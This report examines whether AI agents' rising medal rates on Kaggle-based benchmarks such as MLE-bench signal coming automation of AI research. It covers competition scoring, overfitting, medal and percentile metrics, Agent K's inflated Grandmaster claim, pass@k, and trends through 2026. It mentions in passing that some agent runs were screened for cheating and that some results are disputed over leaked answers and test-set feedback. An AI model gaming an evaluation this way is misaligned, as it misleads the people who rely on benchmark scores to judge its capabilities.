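# Forecasting the automation of machine learning research from competition performance trends

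## Machine learning competitions and the forecasting question

In a machine learning competition, teams build models on supplied data and compete for the best score on test data whose answers they cannot see. The most widely used host is Kaggle, a website that Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). For most of Kaggle's history, the competitors were people. Since 2024, researchers have also entered AI agents in such contests or scored them against the results of old ones. These agents are language models that write and run code, read the results and continue with little or no human help. They now place much higher against human teams than they did in 2024. The forecasting question is whether that rise is an early sign of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers with little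 human direction.

AI systems already do some of that work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes them as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies, and notes that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming. Competition results are tempting evidence about when that might happen because they are public and allow comparison with human performance.

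### How a competition runs

Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, call the format the Common Task Framework. Competitors receive a public training dataset, in which each observation has a list of measurements and a correct label, and try to infer a rule for predicting the label. A referee, in practice a computer program, then applies each rule to test data that the competitors cannot see and reports a score.

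In 2014, physicists ran the Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge on Kaggle. Of 818,238 simulated particle collisions, they released 250,000, each with 30 measurements and a label marking it as signal (a Higgs boson decay) or background (anything else), and kept the rest for scoring. They fixed the metric in advance. Entrants selected the collisions they believed to be signal, and the score estimated the significance, in standard deviations, of the discovery that selection would support. With *s* expected signal events and *b* expected background events in the selection, the score was √(2[(s + b + 10) ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s]). Close to 2,000 people took part, then a record for Kaggle, and the winner scored 3.81.

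Teams usually work on a competition for weeks or months, so Kaggle divides the test data in two to let them track their progress. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), Kaggle shuffles the two parts together and releases all the test observations without labels, so that no team should know which part an observation belongs to. Each team submits predictions for every observation. The server scores both parts but shows only one score, which sets the team's place on the public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reanalysed a contest on predicting photo quality in which teams made 1,830 submissions. Of its 12,000 test samples, 3,600 were used for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one.

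Competitors can often submit up to five times a day. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, a team picks its final entries, normally two, before the deadline. Kaggle then reveals the private leaderboard, which alone determines the winners.

### Overfitting and validation data

Competitions keep a second ranking secret because of overfitting, which happens when a model does well on the data used to build or choose it but worse on new data. Suppose a bank supplies 500 old loan records, half of them defaults, and the columns contain no real information about who defaults. A flexible enough model can memorise all 500 and score 100% on them. If a team instead trains the model on 400 records and sets aside the other 100 as validation data, the model will score about 50% on those 100, which is its true accuracy. But if the team tries 1,000 unrelated models and keeps whichever does best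 on the validation data, that model will score about 66% there by luck alone and about 50% on new loans. The validation score is no longer reliable because the team has used it to choose among so many models.

A public leaderboard is in effect a validation set that all competitors share, and teams can overfit to it as they can to any other validation set. In the Higgs contest, the team at the top of the public leaderboard said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. The winner, Gabor Melis, credited nested cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data so that each record is used for validation, with separate splits for tuning a model and evaluating it.

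M5, a contest to forecast Walmart sales, had a larger upset. According to Bönisch and Losaria, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05, because June sales had risen in previous years and the adjustment improved their public scores. Sales did not rise in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, and teams that had not adjusted their forecasts climbed 1,000 to 5,000 places.

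Such collapses are unusual. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests and found little sign that teams had overfitted to the public data. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most exceptions had a clear cause, such as a tiny test set or a non-random split. Bönisch and Losaria, using a different measure, found that scores typically moved by 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. This is more worrying, but the figure also includes the effects of chance and of real differences between the public and private data.

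Ranks are less reliable than scores. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many teams have nearly the same score, random noise can move a team a long way up or down the ranking without any overfitting. A resampling study of the Higgs results found that first place was secure, but the teams in second and third could have swapped places. A private leaderboard is therefore a fairly reliable test of who can do the task well, but a weaker guide to the order of similarly good teams.

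### Grades of automated research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They use "automation" for AI doing any part of this, from suggesting hypotheses to forming whole research teams. This definition is sensible for measurement but too broad for a forecast, since the two ends of the range could arrive years apart, so it helps to separate three grades of automation.

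The lowest grade of automation is doing assigned engineering tasks. For example, a researcher decides that a training program needs debugging, assigns the job to the system and checks the result. At the middle grade, a person supplies the question, and the system designs the experiments, runs them and reports an answer. The highest grade is directing a research programme, which means deciding which questions deserve scarce computing power, abandoning the ones that lead nowhere and working out what the findings imply for the next round of research.

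*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses a finer scale. It lists more than sixty research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. AI "leads" a task on this scale when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work in this sense as of August 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Leading a task is compatible with either of the two lower grades, but it falls well short of directing a programme, because people still make the request and approve the result.

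A Kaggle entry falls somewhere between an assigned task and a set project. The entrant does the work from raw data to a finished model, but the host chooses the question and decides what counts as success.

People want warning of the higher grades for several reasons. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that automation could make dangerous capabilities arrive faster than the safeguards against them, while governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology. It could also leave fewer people who understand how AI systems are built, even as the amount of work to check grows. Bodkin and colleagues add that companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so rules that take effect at public release miss this risk. They cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

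Some companies address this concern in their safety policies. Google DeepMind has thresholds for the automation and acceleration of machine learning research, and in October 2026 it listed both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proposed its benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions as a measure for such policies. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the field's remaining gaps.

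### Four tests for a leading indicator

A leading indicator, a concept from the study of business cycles, is a measurable quantity that changes before the outcome of interest, by a lead time stable enough to forecast from. New factory orders are a standard example, since firms take orders before they produce the goods. Economists call an indicator coincident if it turns at about the same time as the economy, and lagging if it turns afterwards. Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, describe how the OECD vets candidate indicators. It aims for an average lead of six to nine months with little variation, checks whether the candidate has missed turning points or signalled ones that never came, and requires an economic reason for the link as well as a correlation.

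Adapted to competitions, these requirements become four tests.

1. The indicator moves first.
2. Its lead time is stable.
3. It tracks the same underlying ability as the outcome.
4. It still has room to move.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues class AI performance on research-related evaluations, including MLE-bench, as a leading indicator of the potential to automate research, while Bodkin and colleagues call the same kind of measurement a lagging proxy. Both descriptions can be true, because a high score might come years before an AI system directs a research programme but months after companies began to use the same ability on their own engineering.

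Stability is harder to establish. The OECD can measure how much a lead time varies because economies have passed through many cycles. AI research has not yet been fully automated, so forecasters have no record from which to calculate a typical lead and must rely on partial milestones. Even a long record can mislead, as Marcellino (2005) shows in *Leading Indicators*. Financial variables that had predicted the American economy well in the 1980s were given heavy weights in a prominent index, but then proved of little use in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. Marcellino calls changes of this kind the biggest problem for such forecasts, and warns against relying on any single indicator because recessions have different causes.

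Requiring a shared ability serves the same purpose as the OECD's requirement of an economic reason. Most measures of AI performance have gone up since 2024, so almost any two of them will correlate over the period. A correlation between medals and research automation is therefore informative only if a mechanism links the two, for instance if both depend on the ability to diagnose a failed experiment and choose a better one.

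An indicator's limited range is a bigger problem here than in economics, because a share of medals cannot exceed 100%, while orders can rise and fall indefinitely. Near its ceiling, a benchmark stops distinguishing strong systems from stronger ones, which is called saturation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

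### The inference from rank to automation

Anyone who forecasts automated research from competition results relies, at least implicitly, on a chain of four claims:

- A high rank reflects skill at building models.
- The upward trend in that skill will continue.
- Skill in competitions carries over to research.
- AI systems with research skill will in fact automate research.

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each claim is likely. If each of the four claims had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold together about 41% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how two people who agree on nearly everything about the evidence can reach quite different forecasts.

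There are reasonable arguments for trusting the chain. It is hard to do well on a private leaderboard by luck, and human teams competing for money and reputation have set the standard. The tasks also resemble real work, since the MLE-bench team chose competitions to reflect skills that engineers use daily at leading AI companies, and solving them takes repeated trial and error. Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that competition for places on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances. The standard example is the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, where the success of one neural network is often taken as the start of the deep learning era. If people have made so much of their progress by competing on leaderboards, a machine that does well on them is plausibly doing something close to research.

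The Higgs contest both supports and complicates this argument. Tianqi Chen and Bing Xu released a new algorithm, XGBoost, early in the competition and helped others use it. Many participants did, including some in the top ten, and it became one of the main tools on Kaggle. So the contest produced research of lasting value, but a forecaster who looked only at the ranks would have missed it, because Chen and Xu finished 45th. Their contribution earned recognition only because a human jury awarded a special prize.

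Sceptics object to every step of this argument. Hardt summarises the critics' case, which includes Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistic becomes less reliable once people compete to raise it. Critics also hold that test scores mislead most when used to compare humans with machines. A person who wins medals has usually picked up other abilities along the way, which an agent may lack. Kaggle's problems and many of their solutions are public, so a model's training data may include them. Results also depend heavily on how evaluators set up the agent, so a trend is hard to interpret when the set-up changes from year to year.

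Even if AI can do machine learning research, obstacles to automation remain, such as the difficulty of fitting AI into an organisation's work and the limited supply of computing power for experiments. But the most damaging objection to a forecast that gives a date may be one that Chan, Padarath and colleagues raise about all evaluations of this type. Research has vaguer goals than a benchmark, takes longer and gives messier feedback. Rising scores can therefore show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

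## How an automated system is ranked against human teams

Most published ranks for agents come from competitions that had already ended. Researchers run the agent on the old problem, score its predictions and work out where that score would have fallen on the final human leaderboard. Many use MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, or a subset of it, so how OpenAI built it affects what most reported medals and percentiles mean.

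### Rebuilding a finished competition

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI packaged 75 Kaggle competitions, each with its description, its data, a program that computes its metric and a copy of its private leaderboard. They sorted the competitions into three tiers by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The low tier has 22 competitions (under two hours), the medium tier 38 (two to ten hours) and the high tier 15 (more than ten hours). The low tier also serves as MLE-bench Lite, a version of the benchmark that costs less to run.

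An agent has 24 hours per contest to produce a file of predictions. By default, it works on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. It can check the format of its file any number of times, but the check returns no score, so the agent has no equivalent of Kaggle's public leaderboard. The rules forbid it from looking up other people's solutions or filling in predictions from its own knowledge instead of building a model.

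Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a contest ends. Chan and colleagues therefore made new test sets for most contests from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. In a contest on recognising dog breeds, for example, Kaggle graded people on 10,357 photographs. The benchmark grades agents on about 1,000 of the 10,222 photographs that people had for training, and agents train on the rest. The new test set for a contest on kidney images has only three samples. Kaggle had released the test labels for a few contests, including one on detecting insults in online comments, so the benchmark uses the original test sets for those.

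Agents and people usually face different test sets, and agents have slightly less data to learn from. The researchers checked that Kaggle's sample submission for each contest scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and they expect agents' scores to be comparable with human ones, especially on average. That is reasonable for a rate over 75 contests but less safe for a single contest, where a slightly easier test set could move an agent above many teams in the ranking.

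### Medals and percentiles

Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, gold goes to the top 14 (10 plus 0.2% of 2,000), silver to the rest of the top 100 and bronze to the rest of the top 200. MLE-bench's main figure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least bronze. Chan and colleagues apply these thresholds to all 75 contests, including some in which Kaggle gave no medals. A 100% medal rate would mean medal-level results in all 75. As of October 2024, only nine people had won medals in that many competitions.

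The main alternative is the percentile. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a paper from Meta about an agent of the same name, calculate it as

P = 100(N − R)/(N − 1),

where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank, with 1 the best. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0. Rank 200 of 2,000 gives 100 × 1,800/1,999, or 90.0, so a medal in a contest of that size requires about the 90th percentile. With 50 teams, bronze extends down to rank 20, which is only the 61st percentile.

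A few small contests can have a large effect on medal counts. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) examined 306 submissions that six versions of an agent made to 17 MLE-bench Lite contests. Of the 31 gold medals, 17 came from a contest on detecting insults, which had only 50 teams, so a place in the top five was enough for gold. Nine other contests produced no medals, and an agent could improve a great deal on those without changing its medal rate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentiles for this reason, noting that a rise from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task does not show up in medals.

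A forecaster's choice between medal rate and mean percentile can change which system appears to be ahead. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared agents on 30 MLE-bench contests, with 24 hours for each. CobraAgent had a higher medal rate than the stronger version of AIRA2 (78.9% against 72.2%) but a lower mean percentile (72.7 against 81.5). AIRA2 also won gold in 41.1% of attempts, against CobraAgent's 16.7%. AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one, so this is not a fair test of the two designs.

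Percentiles also mislead when many teams have similar scores. In a contest on English text normalization (converting written forms such as "$5" into spoken words), Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 ranked at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. That gain of 2.6 percentage points moved the agent past more than 100 of the 261 teams. Even the weaker version was right more than 96% of the time, but a reader who saw only its percentile might think it performed badly.

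Ties also complicate the ranking. In a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect score of 1.0. A submission that scored 0.99996 earned no medal, although it ranked at the 87.7th percentile. Ko and colleagues define the percentile as the share of entries that a submission beats, which puts a perfect score at the 87.7th percentile too. If all 150 teams counted as joint first, the formula above would give 100.

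Averaging over many contests limits the effect of any one leaderboard. Mean percentile is the better guide to gradual progress, while the medal rate shows how often an agent reaches the top of the field. Measuring how much better one agent's predictions are than another's requires the raw scores.

### Elo ratings and Agent K

Medals and percentiles also don't account for the strength of the other entrants. Rank 200 of 2,000 counts the same against beginners as against experts. Rating systems are designed to correct for this. In Elo, which is used in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the available game points. Players who score more than their ratings predict gain rating points. Elo-MMR extends the idea to contests with many entrants by treating each contest as a set of head-to-head match-ups, so finishing above strong entrants counts for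 more than finishing above weak ones.

*Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, November 2024) used Elo-MMR to rate Agent K, an agent the team built at Huawei. Agent K submitted its predictions to Kaggle, which graded them on its own test data, so the rating avoided MLE-bench's problem of two test sets. The team compared Agent K with 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the same contests. Its rating of 1542 was higher than about 63% of theirs and fell within the middle half of the ratings of the Grandmasters among them. Grandmaster is Kaggle's top rank, and in competitions it requires five gold medals.

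The claim in the title also rests on a medal count. By Kaggle's thresholds, Agent K's results were worth six golds, three silvers and seven bronzes. But the researchers applied those thresholds to every type of contest, including practice contests and contests run by members of the Kaggle community, many of which award no medals. Two of the golds came from practice contests with 693 and 765 teams. Two more came from contests with 41 and 37 teams, where gold meant finishing in the top four and the top three, respectively. The 37-team contest, listed on Kaggle as "sbu-ai-finalproject", was apparently coursework.

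These results do not support ranking Agent K as a Grandmaster. Human Grandmasters win gold medals in contests that award them, against people who also want to win them. The study also favoured Agent K by including only the 65 contests that it had managed to set up and enter. MLE-bench, by contrast, counts a failure to produce a valid entry as an attempt without a medal. The comparison of ratings is also weak, because it used only the contests that people shared with Agent K, and Grandmasters may not have tried hard in practice contests.

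The study's head-to-head comparison is fairer because the team gave human entrants the same unofficial medals. Agent K beat 14% of the people, lost to 6%, and tied with the other 80%, based on the share of their common contests in which each won gold.

Grosnit and colleagues addressed several of these problems in a 2025 revision, *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science*. The new version of Agent K entered 81 contests and had a rating of 1694, higher than 82% of 7,311 people and slightly above the median for Masters, the rank below Grandmaster. The revision also separates results in contests that awarded medals from results in those that did not. In the contests that awarded medals, Agent K's results were worth four golds and four silvers, one gold short of the Grandmaster requirement. Its results in the other contests were counted as five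 golds, four silvers and twelve bronzes. The team acknowledges that contests vary in difficulty and that Agent K had not entered the newer, less conventional kinds of featured contest, such as those on designing agents.

### What counts as one attempt

Because an agent's result varies from run to run, researchers using MLE-bench usually run it at least three times on each contest, with a different random seed each time, and report the average. The best system in the original 2024 tests was OpenAI's o1-preview model in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle problems. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, which later systems have far exceeded. The harness matters as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but only 0.8% with a general-purpose harness called MLAB.

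Researchers also report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. If an agent makes *n* runs at a contest and *c* of them earn medals, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes a medal is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. This measure, pass@k, is the average of that chance over all the contests. For example, suppose 4 of 16 runs at a contest earn medals. One run has a 25% chance of success, but a selection of eight has a chance of 1 − 495/12,870, or about 96%.

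With eight attempts per contest, o1-preview's result rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. If every attempt in every contest had an independent 16.9% chance of success, the result would have risen to about 77%. The much smaller rise means that its successes were concentrated in certain contests, and that it would probably have kept failing in many others however often it tried.

In conference slides, Chan and colleagues defend pass@k by arguing that a user with an automatic metric can run many attempts and keep the best. This is partly right, but pass@k assumes that the user always picks the best attempt, which would require the hidden test labels. A Kaggle team normally has only two final entries. The 34.1% figure is therefore the most that eight runs could achieve with perfect selection, and it is not comparable with a human rank.

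The same problem arises within a single run. AIDE can write hundreds of programs in 24 hours but must submit the predictions of only one. It chooses the program with the best validation score, which may not have the best test score. Chan and colleagues gave AIDE, running GPT-4o, 100 hours per contest and graded its chosen submission every hour. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite experiments with an earlier agent in which choosing the final submission by test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, because the agent had found medal-winning solutions that it did not submit.

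AIRA2 narrows this gap by controlling how it scores its own submissions. It sets aside 10% of the training data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final submission, and it hides both sets of labels from the language model that writes the code. After 24 hours, the submission it chose was about 4 percentile points below its best one. For the version of AIRA2 that used Gemini 3.0, this procedure raised the mean percentile from 56.8 to 71.8 after 24 hours and from 56.3 to 76.0 after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier losses came mostly from noisy, inconsistent scoring rather than overfitting, since results kept improving even when they chose the final submission with the same data that had guided the search.

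### Sampling error

A medal rate also depends on which contests are in the benchmark. Suppose an agent attempts each of 75 contests once and wins medals in 80% of them. If the contests were a random sample of similar contests, the standard error of that rate would be √(0.8 × 0.2/75), or about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 71% to 89%. With the same medal rate on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, the standard error would be 8.5 points.

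Published error margins are often much smaller because they leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of contests. Chan and colleagues report a result of 16.9% for o1-preview, with a standard error of 1.1 points. They ran it 16 times on each contest, and the standard error formula gives 1.1 points if all 1,200 attempts are treated as independent. But 16 attempts at one contest are not independent evidence about contests in general, and adding more runs would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of contests.

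Standard errors in the same table may not be comparable. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' comparison on 30 contests, AIRA2's medal rate is 72.2% with a standard error of 4.7 points, and CobraAgent's is 78.9% with a standard error of 1.1 points. AIRA2's standard error matches the value expected from 90 independent attempts. CobraAgent's is far too small to have been calculated that way and probably reflects only how much the total varied between complete runs of the benchmark, so it does not show that CobraAgent's result is four times as precise.

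A comparison between two agents can be more precise than either agent's rate alone if both attempt the same contests. An unusually easy set would help both, which cancels out much of the luck. This is a good reason to compare results contest by contest. But a difference of two or three points between overall rates is weak evidence that one agent is better.

### Unequal conditions

Even a precise rank compares people and agents that worked under different conditions. Human teams often had weeks or months, while an agent on MLE-bench has 24 hours. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours instead, its medal rate rose only modestly, from 8.7% to 11.8%. An agent can also try more than its time limit suggests. In eight-hour runs by Ko and colleagues, AIDE executed an average of 145 programs per contest, though only 13% of them finished without crashing or running out of time.

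Hardware also differs. Kaggle offers people a free GPU with 16 GB of memory, and many use their own machines. In 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU and 10.2% with two, a difference well within the margin of error. AIRA2 gained much more from extra hardware. With Gemini 3.0 and 24 hours, its medal rate was 41.1% on one GPU and 57.8% on eight. Each GPU was an Nvidia H200 with 141 GB of memory, almost six times as much as the A10 in MLE-bench's standard set-up. AIRA2's longest runs used eight H200s for 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours per contest, compared with the standard 24. A rise in medal rate between runs on different hardware does not by itself show that the underlying model has improved.

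People in a live contest could also follow their public scores, read the forum and borrow from code other teams shared. An agent on MLE-bench can do none of this during its run, although the model may have learned about the contest in training.

Agents have a clearer advantage when they use methods that did not exist when people competed. For example, an agent can enter an old image-recognition contest with a pretrained network that came out years after the deadline. To estimate the effect, Grosnit and colleagues discarded every submission by the 2025 version of Agent K that relied on a model released after the contest had closed, which reduced its medal count from 29 to 19.

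## The rise in medal rates since 2024 and what caused it

In October 2024, the best agent won medals in about one in six of MLE-bench's 75 contests. By August 2026, leading agents won medals in about three in four. The table below gives medal rates from this period as percentages, overall and for each of the three difficulty tiers. Each row lists a harness and the language model it ran.

Teams submitted the table's results up to February 2026 to OpenAI. OpenAI's current figure for o1-preview is 17.1%, compared with 16.9% in the original paper. The August 2026 rows are from *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), the October rows from *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and the November rows from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The table omits disputed results, including 77.8% and 64.4%, which are discussed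 later under leaked answers and test-set feedback.

| Date | Harness | Model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
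| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24–36 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Aug 2026 | Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24–36 | 90.9 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Oct 2026 | Plain coding session | Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 46.7 | 72.4 |
| Oct 2026 | HMA | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 84.8 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 78.2 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | – | – | – | 70.7 |
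| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | – | – | – | 76.0 |

The highest figure, Praxist's 80.0%, needs the most caution because Li, Murtadha and colleagues counted the attempt with the best official score in each contest, after excluding attempts that failed an integrity check. A human team cannot choose its final entry that way. Their 73.3% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is if anything too low, because it counts as failures five contests that had no accepted score after a screen for cheating. In the 70 contests where both systems had a score, Claude Code did better in 36 and Praxist in 33, with one tie. Praxist won more medals mainly because its scores were more often just good enough for one. Its model costs were also far lower, at about $3,054 against $38,370 for Claude Code.

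MLE-bench medal rates since August range from 70.7% to 78.2%. The runs had different time limits and a standard error of about five points, so these results cannot show whether progress has slowed. They also don't cover the newest models. Li, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for a separate code-optimisation task, but earlier models for MLE-bench.

### Easy, medium and hard contests

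Medal rates rose at different times in different tiers. By September 2025, agents won medals in 68% of low-tier contests but only 21–22% of the others. The medium-tier rate then rose to 58% by February 2026 and 78% by October.

Almost all of the growth since February has come from the medium tier. The overall medal rate rose by 11.1 points between MLEvolve's result and the plain session with Claude Opus 5. The medium tier contributed about 10.2 of those points, the high tier 0.9 and the low tier none.

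The medal rate in the high tier, where an engineer would need more than ten hours, has risen about fourfold since 2024 but remains well below the rates in easier tiers. In the October tests, no single model won medals in more than 7 of the 15 high-tier contests (46.7%). One extra medal moves the rate by 6.7 points, so the apparent fall from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 is little evidence of a real decline. The lower rate on long tasks is still an important weakness in the trend for forecasting automated research, because research projects are longer than any of these tasks.

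### How the agents work

AIDE treats a contest as a search over programs. The model writes several complete scripts, and the harness runs each one and records its validation score. The harness then prompts the model to improve a promising script or debug one that crashed. Each new version branches off the script it came from, so the attempts form a tree. The model only writes text and cannot open a data file or run a command itself.

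AIRA-dojo divides this process into a search policy, which selects the program to extend, and operators, which are the instructions for drafting, debugging or improving a program. Researchers can therefore vary one while holding the other fixed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues recount that its developers found that sophisticated policies did not significantly beat the simple policy of extending the best program so far, though noisy scoring complicated the test.

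Later harnesses are more complex. R&D-Agent separates planning from writing code, and ML-Master 2.0 stores lessons from earlier attempts for reuse. MLEvolve still searches a tree of programs but can also combine programs from different branches. In the second half of a run, it gradually shifts from exploring new programs towards refining its best ones.

AIRA2 keeps a population of programs and runs up to eight workers at once, each with its own GPU. Each free worker receives one program to modify or, 15% of the time, two to combine. The harness ranks the N programs by score and picks the program of rank r with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T), where T is 0.2. In a population of ten, the best program has a 45% chance of being picked and the second best 27%, so the search favors strong programs but still sometimes picks weaker ones.

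Praxist runs groups of agents in generations. Each agent plans an experiment, builds a model and receives a score. Other agents then review the results, including the failures, and decide which directions the next generation should continue, check or drop.

A plain coding session omits most of this. The model works in a folder with the data, where it can read and write files, run commands and see the output, and it decides for itself what to try next. Claude Code works this way. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) introduces Malena, a minimal harness that works the same way, to test whether more elaborate designs are worthwhile. Malena provides tools for registering submissions, checking the hardware and running jobs in the background. If the model stops early, Malena reports the time left and prompts it to continue.

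### Better models or better harnesses

Most steps in the series changed both the model and the harness, but two comparisons from 2025 help separate their effects. With o1-preview and a 24-hour limit, switching from AIDE to R&D-Agent raised the medal rate from 17.1% to 22.4%, a gain of 5.3 points. Switching R&D-Agent from o1-preview to GPT-5 then raised it to 35.1%, a gain of 12.7 points, even though the GPT-5 runs lasted only 12 hours. Part of the second gain may be due to the harness, because R&D-Agent's developers may have improved it in the four months between the results.

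AIRA2 provides a better-controlled example. On 30 contests, with eight GPUs and 24 hours, switching from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its medal rate from 57.8% to 72.2%. Li, Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested five models on all 75 contests, giving each model six hours per contest and its developer's own coding harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview won medals in 33.3% of attempts and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 61.3%. Kimi K3 reached 54.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.0% and Claude Opus 5 72.4%.

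These comparisons are the best evidence that the trend reflects the models themselves, but they do not show which ability improved. A newer model may be better at diagnosing failed experiments, but it may also have memorized more about old contests or been trained on text describing newer pretrained networks.

How much a harness helps also depends on the model. In 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 4.9% of attempts in OpenHands, a general coding environment, little more than half its rate in AIDE. By 2026, strong models did better with less structure. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested four harnesses on 16 contests with the two DeepSeek models, and found these medal rates:

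| Harness | Hours | V4-Flash-Preview | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own coding harness | 6 | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | 6.3% | 37.5% |

ScienceFlow and MLEvolve helped the weaker model slightly, adding at most about one medal across 16 contests. With the stronger model, all three specialised harnesses did worse than DeepSeek's own harness, despite having two to four times as much time. A forecaster who tracked progress with one fixed harness could therefore underestimate newer models.

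A harness can also contain human knowledge. ScienceFlow's published medal rate with V4-Flash-Preview is 70.2% on all 75 contests, compared with 33.3% for the same model in a plain session. Li, Zhang and colleagues switched off task-specific starting knowledge in the 16-contest test, and there ScienceFlow's advantage was only 8.3 points. The tests used different contests, so the missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference. But to the extent that a harness supplies advice about the task, the people who wrote that advice helped earn its medals.

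### The EPFL and Apple study

The most systematic attempt to separate these causes is the October 2026 study by Brilliantov and colleagues at EPFL and Apple. They changed the harness one feature at a time while keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same. These experiments mostly used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, with one Nvidia A100 GPU and 29 MLE-bench contests.

The first comparison was between a chat interface and a coding environment, with six hours for each attempt. In the chat version, the model received the contest description and a summary of the data, and had to reply with a complete script. If the script crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. In the coding environment, the model could inspect the data and test its code as it worked.

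Access to the coding environment had by far the largest effect in the study. The two strongest models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, improved greatly, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 benefited. The final DeepSeek V4 models gained more than the preview versions. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the final versions had more training in coding environments and so had learned to do things that previously required a harness. If so, part of the gain from the environment depends on how the model was trained.

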